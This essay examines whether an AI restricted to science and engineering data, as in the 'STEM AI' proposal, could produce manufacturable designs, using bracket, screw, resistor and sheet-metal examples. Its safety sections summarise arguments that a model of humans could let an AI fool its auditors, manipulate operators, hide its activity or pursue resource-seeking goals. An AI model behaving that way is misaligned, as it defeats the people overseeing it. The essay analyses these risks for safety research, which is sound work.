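# Institutional knowledge in AI-generated designs that must be manufacturable

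## The proposal to train AI on engineering alone, and the problem manufacturing poses

Design for manufacturability (DFM) means designing a product so that available processes can make it reliably and at acceptable cost. It matters because a design can satisfy the relevant laws of physics and still be impossible to make. Suppose a designer needs a bracket to hold a pump to a steel frame. The designer knows the pump's weight and how hard it shakes, looks up the strength and stiffness of an aluminum alloy, and computes the lightest shape that will carry the load. The drawing calls for a single piece milled from a solid aluminum block, with a sealed hollow inside its thickest part, a pocket 3 mm wide and 60 mm deep in one side, and two threaded holes 5.83 mm across. The stress calculation is correct and the bracket would hold the pump, but it can't be made as drawn.

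No workshop can make the bracket as drawn. A milling machine removes metal with a rotating cutter, which cannot reach a hollow that has no opening. The pocket needs a cutter at most 3 mm thick and at least 60 mm long, which will bend and vibrate against the metal, so whether a shop can cut it depends on its tools and machines. A machinist could cut the threaded holes with a specially made tool, but no supplier sells a screw that fits them, because the nearest ready-made one, the M6, is 6 mm across. An experienced engineer would open up the hollow, widen the pocket and change the holes to M6 in a few minutes. These changes would make the bracket slightly heavier.

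Calling a design buildable therefore means that a stated set of producers can make it with stated parts and materials, at a stated time and cost. The same drawing may be buildable in one town but not in the next, or this year but not ten years ago.

In DFM, the engineer first chooses a process, then checks the part against the limits of that process. The choice depends on the material, the size, the precision required and above all the quantity. Casting needs an expensive mold that pays for itself over thousands of parts, while milling needs no mold and suits a few dozen. The faults in a drawing also depend on the process. For example, a machine that prints parts from metal powder can form a sealed hollow, but the loose powder stays trapped inside.

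In the checking stage the engineer goes through the part feature by feature, looking at wall thicknesses, corner radii, hole depths and the directions from which a tool has to approach. An ordinary milling machine reaches the part from one side at a time, so for each further side an operator has to turn the part over, clamp it and set the machine up again. Suppose the corrected bracket needs five setups of an hour and a half each, and half an hour of actual cutting. A customer who orders one bracket pays for eight hours of work, while a customer who orders a hundred pays for about 35 minutes per bracket (leaving out the time to load each part), because the whole batch shares the setups. Redesigning the bracket so that all its features lie on two sides may well be worthwhile for the single order but not for the batch of a hundred, although the pump, the load and the metal are the same in both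 cases.

Much of what the engineer uses here is knowledge of what certain firms own, stock and charge for, which isn't in a physics textbook. Human engineers learn it at work, and no one minds. But it is a problem for a family of AI safety proposals to build systems with extensive knowledge of nature and very little knowledge of people.

### STEM AI

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a proposal called STEM AI, after science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems from those fields and use transparency tools, which inspect what a model computes internally, to check that it is not reasoning about anything outside those problems. The hope is that a model with no detailed picture of human behavior would be much less able to trick the people in charge of it.

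Hubinger judges every proposal in the paper on four counts: whether the training objective is one that people would want a system to pursue (outer alignment), whether the trained system pursues it (inner alignment), whether a leading developer could adopt the training without losing its lead, and whether the finished system would do enough of what people want from advanced AI. STEM AI has difficulties on all four. Hubinger expects that if training is pushed to its limit, the best STEM systems will develop instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources, that set them against humans. The sandbox alone does not prevent this, because a model that considers only scientific problems could still build a second model that considers other things. Hubinger therefore suggests that developers either prevent the model from searching internally for ways to reach a goal or make any such search myopic,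 so that it ignores later consequences. Leaving humans out might make either condition easier to enforce, since a system that models agents may become more like an agent itself.

Hubinger argues that confining a system to scientific problems could severely limit its usefulness. Yet solving some purely scientific problems, such as protein folding and nanotechnology, could bring larger economic gains than any other form of advanced AI, and could help cure major illnesses. The system could not do the important work of helping researchers align later AI systems with humans, because it is not allowed to reason about humans. In the bad case, STEM AI would produce powerful technology that makes advanced AI easier to build, without matching progress in making it safe.

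Of the two examples, a protein structure is information, so the work is finished when the computer outputs it, but nanotechnology is useful only once somebody makes something with the equipment they have. Hubinger describes the problems as "abstract", and that word matters a lot when they include engineering. The abstract version of the bracket problem gives a load, a material and an instruction to minimize weight, and the unbuildable drawing is a correct answer to it. The customer's version also includes which cutters the shop has and which screws the supplier sells. A restricted design system, meaning an AI system trained only on science and engineering data in order to keep out knowledge of people and institutions, would have plenty of practice at the abstract version. Hubinger doesn't address whether it could solve the customer's version.

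### The case against human models

Hubinger refers to an earlier essay, *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019), for the reasons to leave humans out. Kumar and Garrabrant ask safety researchers to put more work into systems that do without "human models", meaning learned models of human preferences, judgment or behavior. They distinguish what people want on reflection from the procedures people use to evaluate outcomes, such as approving of something after a limited look. A human model captures the evaluation procedure, and they worry about what happens when a system becomes very good at satisfying that procedure.

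Kumar and Garrabrant's main example is a design problem. Engineers want an advanced AI system to plan the mass transit network of a new city, and they first test it on invented city data. The plans look sensible and come with metrics and supporting arguments. If the system has never modeled humans, a plan that looks good is fair evidence of a good plan, since the system had little to go on except transit. If it has modeled humans, its plans are partly fitted to what humans approve of. Where a bad plan that looks good is easier to produce than a good plan, the engineers should expect to be fooled. Kumar and Garrabrant call this a loss of independent audits. Human modeling raises the mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another, between the system's outputs and the human judgment that checks them. They compare the system to a student who studies past exam papers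 instead of the subject, so that the higher the score, the less it indicates about what the student knows.

They grant that leaving out human models does not remove the problem. Engineers who reject flawed plans, debug the system and try again are also selecting for plans that get past them. But this pressure acts only when someone runs an audit, whereas a system that optimizes against a model of its auditors is under it constantly.

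The argument about manipulation applies the same reasoning to things nobody planned to audit. A system might break into computers its operators believed secure, hide its activity, or manipulate the operators directly. A good psychological model makes all of this much easier, because the system can use it to predict what mistakes people will make and which loopholes they will overlook. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that a system that models humans accurately is very close in design to one that manipulates them successfully, so a modest error in construction could turn one into the other. They add that the worst outcomes of a bug seem to require information about humans. A system that mistakenly pursued puzzle solving without limit would be bad, but one that had an accurate account of human preferences and pursued the opposite would be worse.

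The essay acknowledges difficulties with its own proposal. It is unclear what to do with a system that knows nothing of human wishes, and nobody has a good way to turn a vague request into an exact specification without some model of the person making it. The difficulty most relevant to manufacturing is what the essay calls implicit human models: even tasks that look independent of people "leak at least a little information about their origins in human motivations". Puzzles carry traces of whoever set them, and a transit network is hard to specify without describing its human passengers.

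The same essay lists atomically precise manufacturing, next to theorem proving, as an example of a complex but human-independent task, which is a little surprising after this. That description is easier to accept for a hypothetical process that assembles objects atom by atom, where the limits would be mostly those of chemistry, than for the bracket. The 6 mm screw is just the sort of leak the essay describes. Nothing in the load or the metal favors 6 mm over 5.83 mm, so anyone who sees 6 mm recur in drawing after drawing can infer that somebody settled on it.

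One of the essay's two authors later wrote, in an online discussion of its low placing in a vote on the best posts of 2019, that it had probably failed to convey the real reason for the proposal. On this account, some reasoning about humans is safe, but it is very hard to separate from the dangerous kind. It may be easier to draw a boundary around a subject like better transistors, with humans left outside, and to notice when a system crosses it. The area inside only has to contain enough good behavior to be useful. On this reading, the proposal depends on how well the boundary can be drawn, and manufacturing makes that hard because a system working on better transistors will sooner or later have to consider what a chip factory can make.

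### Two replies

Two objections in the essay's comments bear directly on design work. The first is that avoiding human models necessarily reduces performance. A system could behave in an enormous number of ways, of which its developers want very few. Each bit of information about what they want halves the number of possibilities, so ten bits leave one in 1,024. The most useful system is the one that obtains the most bits and interprets them correctly, but such a system understands people very well, which is what Kumar and Garrabrant hoped to avoid. A system with fewer bits is less useful, and its performance has a ceiling. The commenter concluded that developers should accept human models and learn to deal with them. Research on avoiding them would matter mainly in futures where somebody can accept lower performance, either because one developer is far ahead or because governments coordinate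 very strongly.

The same count works for the bracket. If a given shop can make a share *p* of all load-bearing brackets, a system that draws at random from all of them succeeds with probability *p*. A system that draws only from those the shop can make has narrowed the field by log₂(1/*p*) bits, which is about ten bits if the shop can make one bracket in a thousand. The arithmetic doesn't show where those ten bits come from. Some come from physical constraints that no organization chose, such as a cutter having to reach the metal it removes. Others come from what a particular shop has in stock. All of them are information about desired behavior under the commenter's broad definition, because the customer wants a bracket that somebody can make, but they don't necessarily all help a system understand, predict or deceive a person.

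The other reply answers a broader objection. A reader had argued that it is generally infeasible to avoid modeling humans because human concerns shape practically every concept people use. Perhaps only quantum field theory is an exception, and even that is not clear. Another commenter responded that the goal is to avoid particular hazards, not to achieve independence from humans for its own sake. If a definition of "human-independent" permits only fundamental physics, the commenter argued, it is the wrong definition and should be revised in light of the concrete reasons for wanting the restriction. The commenter listed some outcomes that a developer might aim for. The system might never analyze what kind of agent built it, might do so but never infer such things as that its designer has a small working memory, or might work only on a set field such as biochemistry or electrical engineering.

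By that standard, whether a screw catalog is acceptable depends on what a system can do with it, not on its human origin. The reader who had raised the objection was not fully persuaded, and saw a tradeoff that no definition would remove. This reader also warned that pressure to reduce human modeling might reduce only the explicit part and leave behind implicit modeling that is harder to inspect. In manufacturing, for example, developers could delete every catalog from the training data, and the system would still draw 6 mm holes because the remaining drawings are full of them.

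### What "institutional knowledge" covers

Hubinger writes about models of humans, as do Kumar and Garrabrant. Extending the argument to manufacturing requires a definition, because firms, standards bodies and regulators are staffed by humans but are not themselves humans. Institutional knowledge here means facts that hold because of what organizations make, sell, standardize or regulate, and that would change if those organizations acted differently. The diameter of an M6 screw is such a fact, unlike the melting point of aluminum. The term covers at least three kinds of knowledge, which an engineer would look for in different places.

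*Facts about institutions* describe the organizations themselves. Examples are that a certain supplier exists, delivers in three weeks and discounts orders above a thousand pieces, or that a certain agency inspects pressure vessels and can forbid their sale. An AI that knows such facts has some picture, however thin, of actors who want things and respond to events.

*Conventions produced by institutions* are the results of organizations' decisions, and a person can use them without knowing who decided or why. For example, a committee chose the dimensions of the standard M6 thread, which has a diameter of 6 mm and advances 1 mm per turn. A designer who knows only those two numbers can design a hole that fits the screw.

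*Know-how held inside institutions* is what people in an organization have learned by doing the work, often without writing it down. A machinist may know that one mill vibrates when it cuts deeper than 20 mm, or that one supplier's sheet springs back more than usual after bending. Much of this is physical knowledge about particular objects, but it still counts as institutional because it would change if the shop bought a different mill.

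A single line on a drawing can depend on all of these. "M6, 12 mm deep" uses a convention for specifying threads. The depth may reflect a machinist's experience of where taps break, and the choice of M6 over M5 may reflect a purchasing department's contract. A system that learned only from the finished drawing would have the numbers, but it is unclear how much of the knowledge behind them it could reconstruct.

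### The argument in premises

With these terms, the case that manufacturing defeats the restriction can be set out in four premises.

1. Buildable designs satisfy limits set by the production system (the firms, machines, parts and rules that stand between a drawing and an object) as well as limits set by physics.
2. A system that designs within those limits must hold information about them.
3. That information is institutional knowledge of the kind the restriction was meant to exclude.
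4. Removing it makes the designs unbuildable.

The conclusion is that no system can be both free of institutional knowledge and useful for building.

The bracket example supports premise 1 strongly only if many of the bracket's limits come from organizations rather than geometry, and if those organizational limits substantially change the best design. The premise would hold in fewer cases if a manufacturing process could make nearly any shape from raw material.

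Premise 2 depends on what "hold" means. A designer who has never seen a catalog can still send a drawing to someone who has, get it back marked "no", and try again. If an outside checker like this is enough, the information exists somewhere in the overall process without being stored in the AI system, at least at first. A defender of the premise will answer that a system that receives enough of these verdicts ends up storing the catalog's information anyway.

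People are most likely to talk past one another over premise 3. In premise 1, "institutional knowledge" most naturally means conventions, because an ordinary drawing most visibly has to follow conventions such as thread sizes and sheet thicknesses. But the safety literature gives reasons to exclude models of people, and of the three kinds of institutional knowledge, facts about institutions are the closest to such models. If the term means conventions in one premise and facts about institutions in another, the conclusion does not follow, even if each premise is true on its own reading. To repair the argument, its defender has to show either that buildable designs require facts about institutions, or that a system can infer facts about institutions from their conventions.

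The difficulty in premise 4 is one of degree. A system without the M6 convention might draw a 5.83 mm hole that nobody can use, but it might also draw a plain oversized hole that accepts any of several fasteners and makes the bracket somewhat heavier. In the second case, the lack of institutional knowledge makes the design worse, but the customer still gets a bracket. A design is "unbuildable" only if no such workaround is available or if the workaround costs more than the customer will pay.

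None of the four premises is about danger. The conclusion counts against STEM AI as a safety proposal only if we add a safety premise, that the institutional knowledge needed for buildable designs is itself dangerous for an AI system to have. Without that premise, the conclusion only describes what the system would lack. The knowledge might help a system deceive the engineers who review its work, which was the concern about audits, or it might give the system leverage, the ability to turn knowledge into effects in the world that its operators did not choose. Someone who accepts the four premises but rejects this one would give the system a screw catalog and regard a restriction that forbids screw catalogs as badly drawn. The choice is much harder for someone who also accepts the safety premise, because the restriction is meant to keep out the same knowledge that makes the system worth having.

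## Standard parts, stock sizes and preferred numbers

A catalog part is a component or material that suppliers sell ready-made in set sizes, such as an M6 bolt or 2.5 mm sheet. A stress calculation rarely gives a catalog size, because thickness and diameter can take any value in the calculation. The designer then has to replace the computed value with a size that suppliers sell.

### From a computed size to a catalog size

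Suppose the designer of the pump bracket gives up on milling and decides to fold it from aluminum sheet (how a shop bends the sheet is a separate matter). The pump bends the bracket's flange with a moment *M* of 8 N·m, and the pump's foot needs a flange at least *b* = 60 mm wide. The designer allows a stress *σ* of 150 MPa, which leaves a margin below the strength of the alloy. In a flat strip of thickness *t* the highest bending stress is 6*M*/(*bt*²), so the thinnest flange that will do is

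*t* = √(6*M*/(*bσ*)) = √(6 × 8,000 / (60 × 150)) ≈ 2.31 mm.

The supplier sells 2, 2.5 and 3 mm sheet. The stress would reach 200 MPa in 2 mm sheet, so the designer picks 2.5 mm. The flange is 8% heavier than the calculation required. It can carry 17% more load, because bending strength grows with the square of the thickness.

The next size up is not always the best choice. If the supplier had only 2 and 3 mm sheet, a 3 mm flange would be 30% heavier than the computed one. The designer could instead use 2 mm sheet and widen the flange to 80 mm, which would add only 15% to the computed weight. The stock list would then change the bracket's width, even though it limits only the sheet's thickness. Engineers call a limit that changes the best design an active constraint. The stock list is active here because a designer who could order any thickness would choose a different flange.

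The bolts also have to be rounded up to a standard size. Suppose each one must withstand 9 kN of tension, most of it from tightening, and is made of steel of property class 8.8, a common strength grade. *Mechanical and physical properties of screws according to ISO 898, part 1* (2023), the fastener supplier Bossard's reprint of the relevant international tables, lists a proof stress of 580 MPa for class 8.8. This is the tension per unit of area that a screw must withstand without stretching permanently. Dividing 9,000 N by 580 MPa gives a required stress area (the effective cross-section of the threaded part) of 15.5 mm². An M5 screw is too weak, with a stress area of 14.2 mm² and a proof load of 8,230 N. An M6 has 20.1 mm² and holds 11,600 N, so the designer picks M6. A custom screw with the M5's thread pitch would have needed a diameter of about 5.2 mm.

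The same tables also list an M5 screw in the stronger class 10.9, with a proof load of 11,800 N, slightly more than the M6 in class 8.8. Either screw holds the pump, so the choice depends largely on price and which one the shop already stocks.

Design software goes through similar steps. *Design-Informed Generative Modelling using Structural Optimization* (2023) describes a cantilever frame whose layout and member sizes come from an optimizer. The researchers then replace the computed members with commercially available steel sections. For one member, the closest suitable section is a round tube 60.3 mm across with a 4 mm wall. Because the substitutions can change how the members share the load, the researchers analyze the frame again and check how far it sags. Nobody could derive the 60.3 mm diameter from the forces on a cantilever. It is 2⅜ inches, the outside diameter of a nominal two-inch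 pipe.

Another method includes the catalog in the optimization from the start. *An outer approximation bi-level framework for mixed categorical structural optimization problems* (2022) uses a table of zeros and ones, with a row for each structural element and a column for each catalog choice, which pairs a material with a type of cross-section. The cross-sectional areas stay continuous. An optimizer cannot move gradually from one column to the next, so it has to choose among separate combinations, and their number grows very fast. Ten elements with six choices each already give about 60 million. The method uses no information about who sells the materials or shapes.

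### Why sizes come in geometric steps

The extra weight in the flange depends on how far apart the stock sizes are. Suppose each size is *q* times the one before it. A designer who needs a size *x* between two stock sizes takes the larger, which is *q* times the smaller. Since *x* is greater than the smaller size, the chosen size is less than *q* times *x*. The excess, as a fraction of *x*, is therefore less than *q* − 1 for both thin wire and a ship's cable. If the sizes are evenly spaced instead, the percentage excess can be much larger for small parts. With sizes 1 mm apart, a designer who needs 1.01 mm has to take 2 mm, which is nearly double, while one who needs 20.01 mm takes 21 mm, which is about 5% more than needed.

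Geometric spacing also covers a range with the fewest sizes. If a size may exceed the requirement by at most a fraction *e*, it can serve requirements down to 1/(1 + *e*) of itself. Covering the range from *a* to *b* then takes at least ln(*b*/*a*)/ln(1 + *e*) sizes, and geometric spacing achieves that minimum. For a tenfold range and an excess of at most 26%, ten sizes are enough. With even spacing, it takes about 35 sizes to meet the same limit at the bottom of the range.

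The ten-size solution is the R10 series, one of the Renard series of preferred numbers. Each step multiplies by the tenth root of 10, about 1.259, and rounding gives 1, 1.25, 1.6, 2, 2.5, 3.15, 4, 5, 6.3 and 8, after which the pattern repeats ten times larger. Rounding makes the steps slightly uneven, and the widest, from 1.25 to 1.6, is 28%. R5, R20 and R40 work the same way with 5, 20 and 40 steps. The bracket's 2.5 mm sheet is on the R10 list, but the M6 screw is not, because the nearest R10 value is 6.3. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) *Guide to the choice of series of preferred numbers* (1973) permits rounder values in such cases, as an exception.

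The series are named after Charles Renard, a captain in the French army's engineer corps who worked on lighter-than-air craft from 1877 to 1879. According to the history in ISO (1955), Renard graded cotton rope by its mass per meter, so that the mass increased tenfold after a fixed number of steps. Ropemakers could then produce the rope before anyone knew which installation would use it.

The steps should be equal ratios for mathematical reasons, but those reasons don't determine how large the ratio should be. ISO's *Guide to the use of preferred numbers* (1973) explains that wide steps waste material and make products more expensive to manufacture, while close steps raise the cost of tooling and inventory. The best ratio therefore changes with the cost of metal, tools and storage.

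### The resistor series

Electronics uses different ratios. Resistors come in "E series" with 3, 6, 12, 24 or more values for each tenfold increase. *Preferred number series for resistors and capacitors* (2015), a standard of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), ties the number of values to the tolerance, meaning how far a resistor may be from its labeled value. With a tolerance of 10%, a resistor labeled 10 ohms may be between 9 and 11 ohms, and one labeled 12 ohms may be between 10.8 and 13.2. Closer spacing would make these ranges overlap heavily, and wider spacing would leave gaps. For a tolerance *τ*, the ranges just meet when each value is (1 + *τ*)/(1 − *τ*) times the last. At 10% that ratio is 1.222, close to the E12 ratio of 1.212 (the twelfth root of 10). At 20% it is 1.5, close to the E6 ratio of 1.468.

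This is a good engineering reason, but it was not the only consideration. According to the preface to the previous edition, IEC (1963), a committee meeting in Stockholm in 1948 agreed unanimously that preferred values for resistors and small capacitors were among the most urgent items to standardize. The responsible committee would have preferred to use the tenth root of 10, in line with ISO practice. However, several countries had already adopted the twelfth root because they had standardized tolerances of 5, 10 and 20%. It was not practicable to change their commercial practice, so the committee adopted the twelfth root with regret and accepted the series in Paris in 1950. Later the British national committee proposed finer series for more precise components. Twelve countries voted to publish them and five, including the United Kingdom, voted against.

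Eight of the 24 values in the E24 series depart from its formula, which gives 32 and 83, for example, where the standard has 33 and 82. The IEC explains in a note that correcting them never seemed appropriate, given the history of the series. An AI system given only mathematics and the variation in a production process could work out why resistor values should grow by a constant ratio, but not that 33 is on sale and 32 isn't.

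### How much information a choice carries

Picking one of *N* sizes conveys at most log₂ *N* bits. Bossard's table of coarse threads has 20 diameters, from M3 to M39, so the choice of diameter conveys at most 4.3 bits. The 11 diameters up to M16 come in nine property classes and the nine larger ones in eight. That makes 171 combinations, so choosing both diameter and class conveys at most 7.4 bits. The true figure is lower when some sizes are more common. If half of all screws were M6 and the rest were spread evenly over the other 19 diameters, the choice of diameter would convey 3.1 bits on average.

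What a reader learns from the choice depends on what the reader already knows. Someone who knows the load, the steel, the size list and the designer's rule of always taking the next size up can predict the M6 and learns nothing from seeing it. If the reader knows the load and the steel but has never seen the list, a designer's choice of 6 mm when 5.2 mm was needed suggests that the list probably has no size in between. A model could piece together much of a size list from many such drawings, a possibility that a later section examines.

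The list of diameters contains very little information. Each of the twenty diameters in the table is a multiple of 0.5 mm and no larger than 40 mm, so it is one of 80 possible values and takes 6.3 bits to write down. The whole list takes about 126 bits, less than a short sentence of plain text. Such a list is still institutional knowledge under the definition used here, because other committees could have chosen other diameters.

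### Sizes, stock and suppliers

A supplier's catalog mixes three kinds of information: the sizes that a standard or an industry recognizes, such as M5, M6, M7 and M8; the current availability of each size; and commercial details, which are the supplier's name, the price and the lead time between order and delivery.

A designer needs the list of standard sizes, because the thread in the hole has to match the thread on the screw, and also needs to know which sizes are readily available. Bossard's table lists an M7 between M6 and M8, and a designer whose bolt had to hold 12 kN could choose it from the table. The drawing would be correct by the standard, but many shops would have to order the screw specially or ask for a change to M8.

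Mechanical drawings rarely include commercial details. A buyer can order a screw from many suppliers given only "M6, class 8.8" and a length. Price still matters when the designer chooses between two workable designs, such as the M6 and the stronger M5, and lead time matters if the customer needs the bracket next week. But the designer can compare prices and lead times without knowing the supplier's name, which is mainly useful to the person who places the order. A size list that included relative costs and lead times would let the designer choose between the screws and rule out parts that would arrive too late.

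This separation is less clear for complicated parts. Any M6 screw of the right class and length will fit the bracket, but two memory chips of the same capacity may behave differently enough that an engineer has to test each one before using it in a product. The recent shortage of memory chips shows where the separation holds.

### When the catalog changes

The circuit-board maker TechNexion told customers in its *DDR and eMMC Allocation Notice* (December 2025) that Micron, Samsung, SK Hynix and other suppliers had postponed memory deliveries and withdrawn commitments. The company attributed the worsening shortage to demand from large data centers, which the chip makers were supplying first.

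The Raspberry Pi 4, a small, cheap computer on a single circuit board, changed in two ways during this period. First, its manufacturer added memory suppliers. By February 2026 it had approved six chips from two additional makers, listed by part number in the product change notice *PCN 30* (2026). A later release of the notice lists 13 chips from five makers. Both releases give the mechanical and electrical changes to the board as "None", although the boards need recent firmware to support the new chips. The circuit board therefore did not need to change for a new supplier's chip once somebody had tested the chip.

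The second change altered the board itself. Raspberry Pi's *PCN 45* (2026), dated January 30, announced a board with space for a second memory chip on its underside, which required moving some small components. The stated purpose was to make memory supply more flexible. The German technology site heise explains in *Raspberry Pi 4 now comes with two memory chips* that, during the shortage, two 2 GB chips might cost less than a single 4 GB chip. The company had previously avoided two-chip layouts to keep the board cheap, because routing signals to a second chip is difficult on a small board with few layers. Once memory prices rose far enough, a more expensive board became worth paying for. The site expected no difference in performance, and the notice again lists no electrical changes.

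So the best layout changed although the computer's task and the laws governing its circuits stayed the same. The notice also mentions an improved soldering method as a reason for the new board, so the shortage was not the only cause. The old layout was still usable, and the company planned to produce both versions side by side. But the shortage changed the cost of keeping to one chip, and a designer who had last looked at prices two years earlier would have had no reason to add the second site.

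Other firms made similar changes. Evertiq's *Memory shortage pushes engineers to design around availability, survey finds* (2026) reports on a survey of more than 100 engineers in North America and Europe. Of these, 36% had redesigned products around memory they could reliably get, 27% had moved to older or more readily available types, and 11% had discontinued products. Memphis Electronic, which ran the survey with EETech, sells memory, and engineers with supply problems may have been more likely to respond, so the percentages probably don't hold for engineers in general. Still, Tom's Hardware's *AI-induced memory shortage is changing how devices are built*, which draws on Reuters reporting, also describes small phone and laptop makers changing their designs, and says they have more trouble finding chips than paying for them.

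Some products could not be kept in production even with a redesign. Tom's Hardware reported that Pine64, which makes Linux computers and phones, halted all production of this hardware until at least mid-2027. Its existing designs are technically no worse than before, but they cannot be built for now.

One supplier can also drop a part that others still make, and manufacturers can resume making a part they had stopped producing. Uko (2026), in *Micron discontinues 2GB GDDR7 chips for gaming GPUs*, reports that Micron stopped making 2 GB chips of GDDR7, a type of graphics memory, in favor of larger ones. Samsung and SK Hynix already led the market for the 2 GB size, so it remained available, but from one fewer supplier. Roach and Alcorn (2026), in *Production of DDR4 memory and motherboards is restarting amid unprecedented memory shortages*, report that manufacturers were again making DDR4,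 an older generation of computer memory, and the circuit boards that accept it, so a designer who had ruled out DDR4 as obsolete would soon have been wrong.

### Learning the sizes without the suppliers

A defender of a restricted design system can accept all of this and reply that a size list is a short public table. A developer could give the system the 20 thread diameters, the R10 numbers and the E24 values as plain numbers, without mentioning who sells the parts or who sat on the committee. The system would then draw M6 holes and 2.5 mm flanges as well as anyone. It would contain the permitted sizes as rules, much as a chess program contains the rule for how a knight moves, and it's hard to see how this would help it manipulate an engineer.

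The reply works well for resistors, whose E24 values have stayed the same since before 1952, and for screws and sheet. It works less well for memory chips, because a table of the parts on sale can go out of date within months. The developer would have to keep sending the system new tables, with relative costs but still without suppliers' names. If a part vanished from the table or its cost jumped, the system could infer that something had happened among the people who make it.

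## Process limits and shop-specific manufacturing rules

A table of thread diameters is the same for every workshop, but other limits on the bracket vary between workshops. The sealed hollow in the milled version breaks a process limit, which geometry or physics imposes on every workshop using the process. A maximum depth for its narrow pocket is a shop-specific rule, which depends on a producer's machines, tools, settings or habits. A developer who wants a restricted design system to include knowledge of how metal behaves, but not of what particular firms own, would have to separate the two kinds of limit.

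In *BenDFM*, Ballegeer and Benoit (2026) found that researchers who train models to predict manufacturability use the word for quite different things. They sort measures of manufacturability along two axes. The first is how much a measure depends on a production setup, which includes the machines, the tools and the order of operations. The second is whether it measures feasibility (whether the shop can make the part at all) or effort (how long the part takes to make and what it costs).

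A milled part with a sealed hollow is infeasible in every setup. A part that collides with a particular cutter is infeasible only until the shop finds a thinner one. Among measures of effort, the number of directions from which a tool must approach the part depends only on its shape, while machining time and price depend on the setup. For example, the online fabricator SendCutSend quotes $38.04 for one small galvanized steel part and $9.80 each for a hundred (*CNC Bending services*).

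Ballegeer and Benoit point out that a measure can easily move from one category to another. A hole 40 mm deep and 5 mm across has a depth-to-diameter ratio of 8 in any shop, because the ratio depends only on geometry. It gives a fair idea of how hard the hole is to drill. But a rule that rejects every hole with a ratio above 5 is based on particular drills, and a shop with better ones would set the threshold higher.

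An earlier dataset of drilled holes used a threshold of this kind to label some holes unmanufacturable. Its shapes and yes-or-no labels look like geometric data, but the labels reflect an assumption about tools. A developer who deleted every document that names a company would probably keep this dataset.

### Predicting the limits of one simulated shop

Companies rarely archive designs that nobody could make, so Ballegeer and Benoit simulated 20,000 sheet-metal parts, some of them impossible to make. Their program starts with a flat sheet 2 to 6 mm thick and adds bent strips, called flanges, one at a time. In a real workshop, a press brake makes these bends by using a long blade (the punch) to push the sheet down into a V-shaped channel (the die).

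The program replays each bend in 5° steps and checks whether the punch or the die would cut into the part. It tries three positions along the tool and records a collision only if none of them works. It tests every part with the same tools, a punch 10 mm thick and a die with a 40 mm opening. A separate check unfolds the part to see whether the flat pattern overlaps itself, because no shop can cut an overlapping pattern from a single sheet, whatever its tools.

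Ballegeer and Benoit then trained two types of neural network to predict these results from the finished shape. UV-Net represents the part as a graph of its faces and the edges where they meet, while PointNext uses 1,024 points sampled from the surface. Neither network received a description of the tools or the order of the bends. The baseline in the table is a random guess on the yes-or-no tasks and the average on the other two.

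| Task | Depends on the setup? | UV-Net | PointNext | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat pattern overlaps itself | No | 81.8% correct | 76.1% correct | 50% correct |
| Tool collides with part | Yes | 76.1% correct | 73.8% correct | 50% correct |
| Area of sheet needed | No | off by 14.6 cm² | off by 20.2 cm² | off by 89.8 cm² |
| Times the operator flips the part | Yes | off by 0.54 | off by 0.59 | off by 0.98 |

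Both networks did worse on the setup-dependent tasks. The gap was modest for feasibility, at 5.7 percentage points for UV-Net and 2.3 for PointNext. It was much larger for effort, where UV-Net removed 84% of the baseline's error on sheet area but only 45% on flips.

The feasibility tasks used different sets of parts, so their scores are not strictly comparable. However, the collision task should have been easier to learn, because it had more than twice as many parts and they generally had fewer bends. The result for flips is simpler to explain, because the number of flips depends on the order in which the shop makes the bends, and the networks had to guess that order.

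The punch and die never changed, so a network that predicts collisions correctly 76% of the time has learned something about those particular tools from yes-or-no labels alone. Ballegeer and Benoit did not test it with another shop's tools, where it might do much worse. They also did not make any of the parts, and their simulation leaves out springback, the tendency of bent metal to open up again when the punch lifts.

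The dataset's shortest flange is 75 mm, so it also provides no information about short flanges, which is where problems arise for the bracket.

### Bending the bracket

The sheet-metal bracket has a back plate that bolts to the frame and a flange, 60 mm wide and 2.5 mm thick, that carries the pump. Suppose the designer also wants a 10 mm lip along the flange's outer edge to stop the pump's foot from sliding off. The flange and the lip each need a 90° bend.

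If the middle of a sheet of thickness *t* keeps its length, bending the sheet to an inside radius *r* stretches its outer face by a fraction *t*/(2*r* + *t*). That is 33% when the radius equals the thickness, and about 8% when the radius is six times the thickness. Ductile metals can stretch by a third in a bend, but more brittle ones crack. *What to know about sheet metal bend radius and minimum flange* (Davis, 2017) recommends a radius equal to the thickness for steel and other ductile metals. The aluminum alloy 6061-T6 needs at least six times the thickness, which would give the bracket a bulky 15 mm radius. The alloy 5052-H32 bends about as well as mild steel, so the designer picks it and draws a 2.5 mm radius.

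The die determines the lip's minimum length. At the end of a 90° bend, the sheet sits in the die as a V, with each leg sloping at 45° and resting on one edge of the opening. For an opening of width *W*, each edge is *W*/2 to the side of the bend, so a leg must be at least (*W*/2)/cos 45° ≈ 0.71*W* long to reach it. A shorter leg slips into the die before the bend is finished. Optimate's *Design information for bending* gives the same formula for the minimum length and calls it "tool-related".

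The toolmaker AMADA (2025) recommends a die opening six times the thickness for sheet up to 2.5 mm. The bracket would then need a 15 mm opening and a leg of at least 10.6 mm, so its 10 mm lip is slightly too short. An opening of five times the thickness, the narrow end of Davis's range, would reduce the minimum leg to 8.8 mm, but the narrower die puts more pressure on the sheet and marks it more. A shop with a folding machine could avoid the problem, because it clamps the sheet and swings the edge up without a V-shaped die.

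The second bend can also cause a collision. The back plate, flange and lip form a U, and as the shop makes the second bend, the leg it has already bent swings up toward the punch and the frame of the machine. The BenDFM program checks for this kind of collision. In *Expanded Bending Support*, the fabricator OSH Cut announced that it could accept much larger side flanges because its new press brake had more clear height and taller tools. It had also bought gooseneck punches, which are curved to leave room for a leg that is already bent. With this equipment, the company could make some parts that its customers could not order before.

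### What three fabricators accept

Published limits show how much such equipment matters. SendCutSend lists the minimum flange and the die for each sheet it bends. Xometry's *Design Tips for Sheet Metal Bending* gives minimums for typical tooling. Protolabs' *Design for Sheet Metal Fabrication Toolkit* gives a formula based on the thickness and the bend radius, which the company ties to its own tools. The table gives the shortest flange each company accepts for a 90° bend. The Protolabs figures assume the Protolabs tool with the radius closest to SendCutSend's for that sheet.

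| Sheet | SendCutSend | Xometry | Protolabs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 mm aluminum | 11.8 mm | 12 mm | 9.4 mm |
| 3 mm mild steel | 11.8 mm | 12.5 mm | 9.1 mm |
| 2.5 mm stainless steel | 18.6 mm | 12 mm | 11.1 mm |

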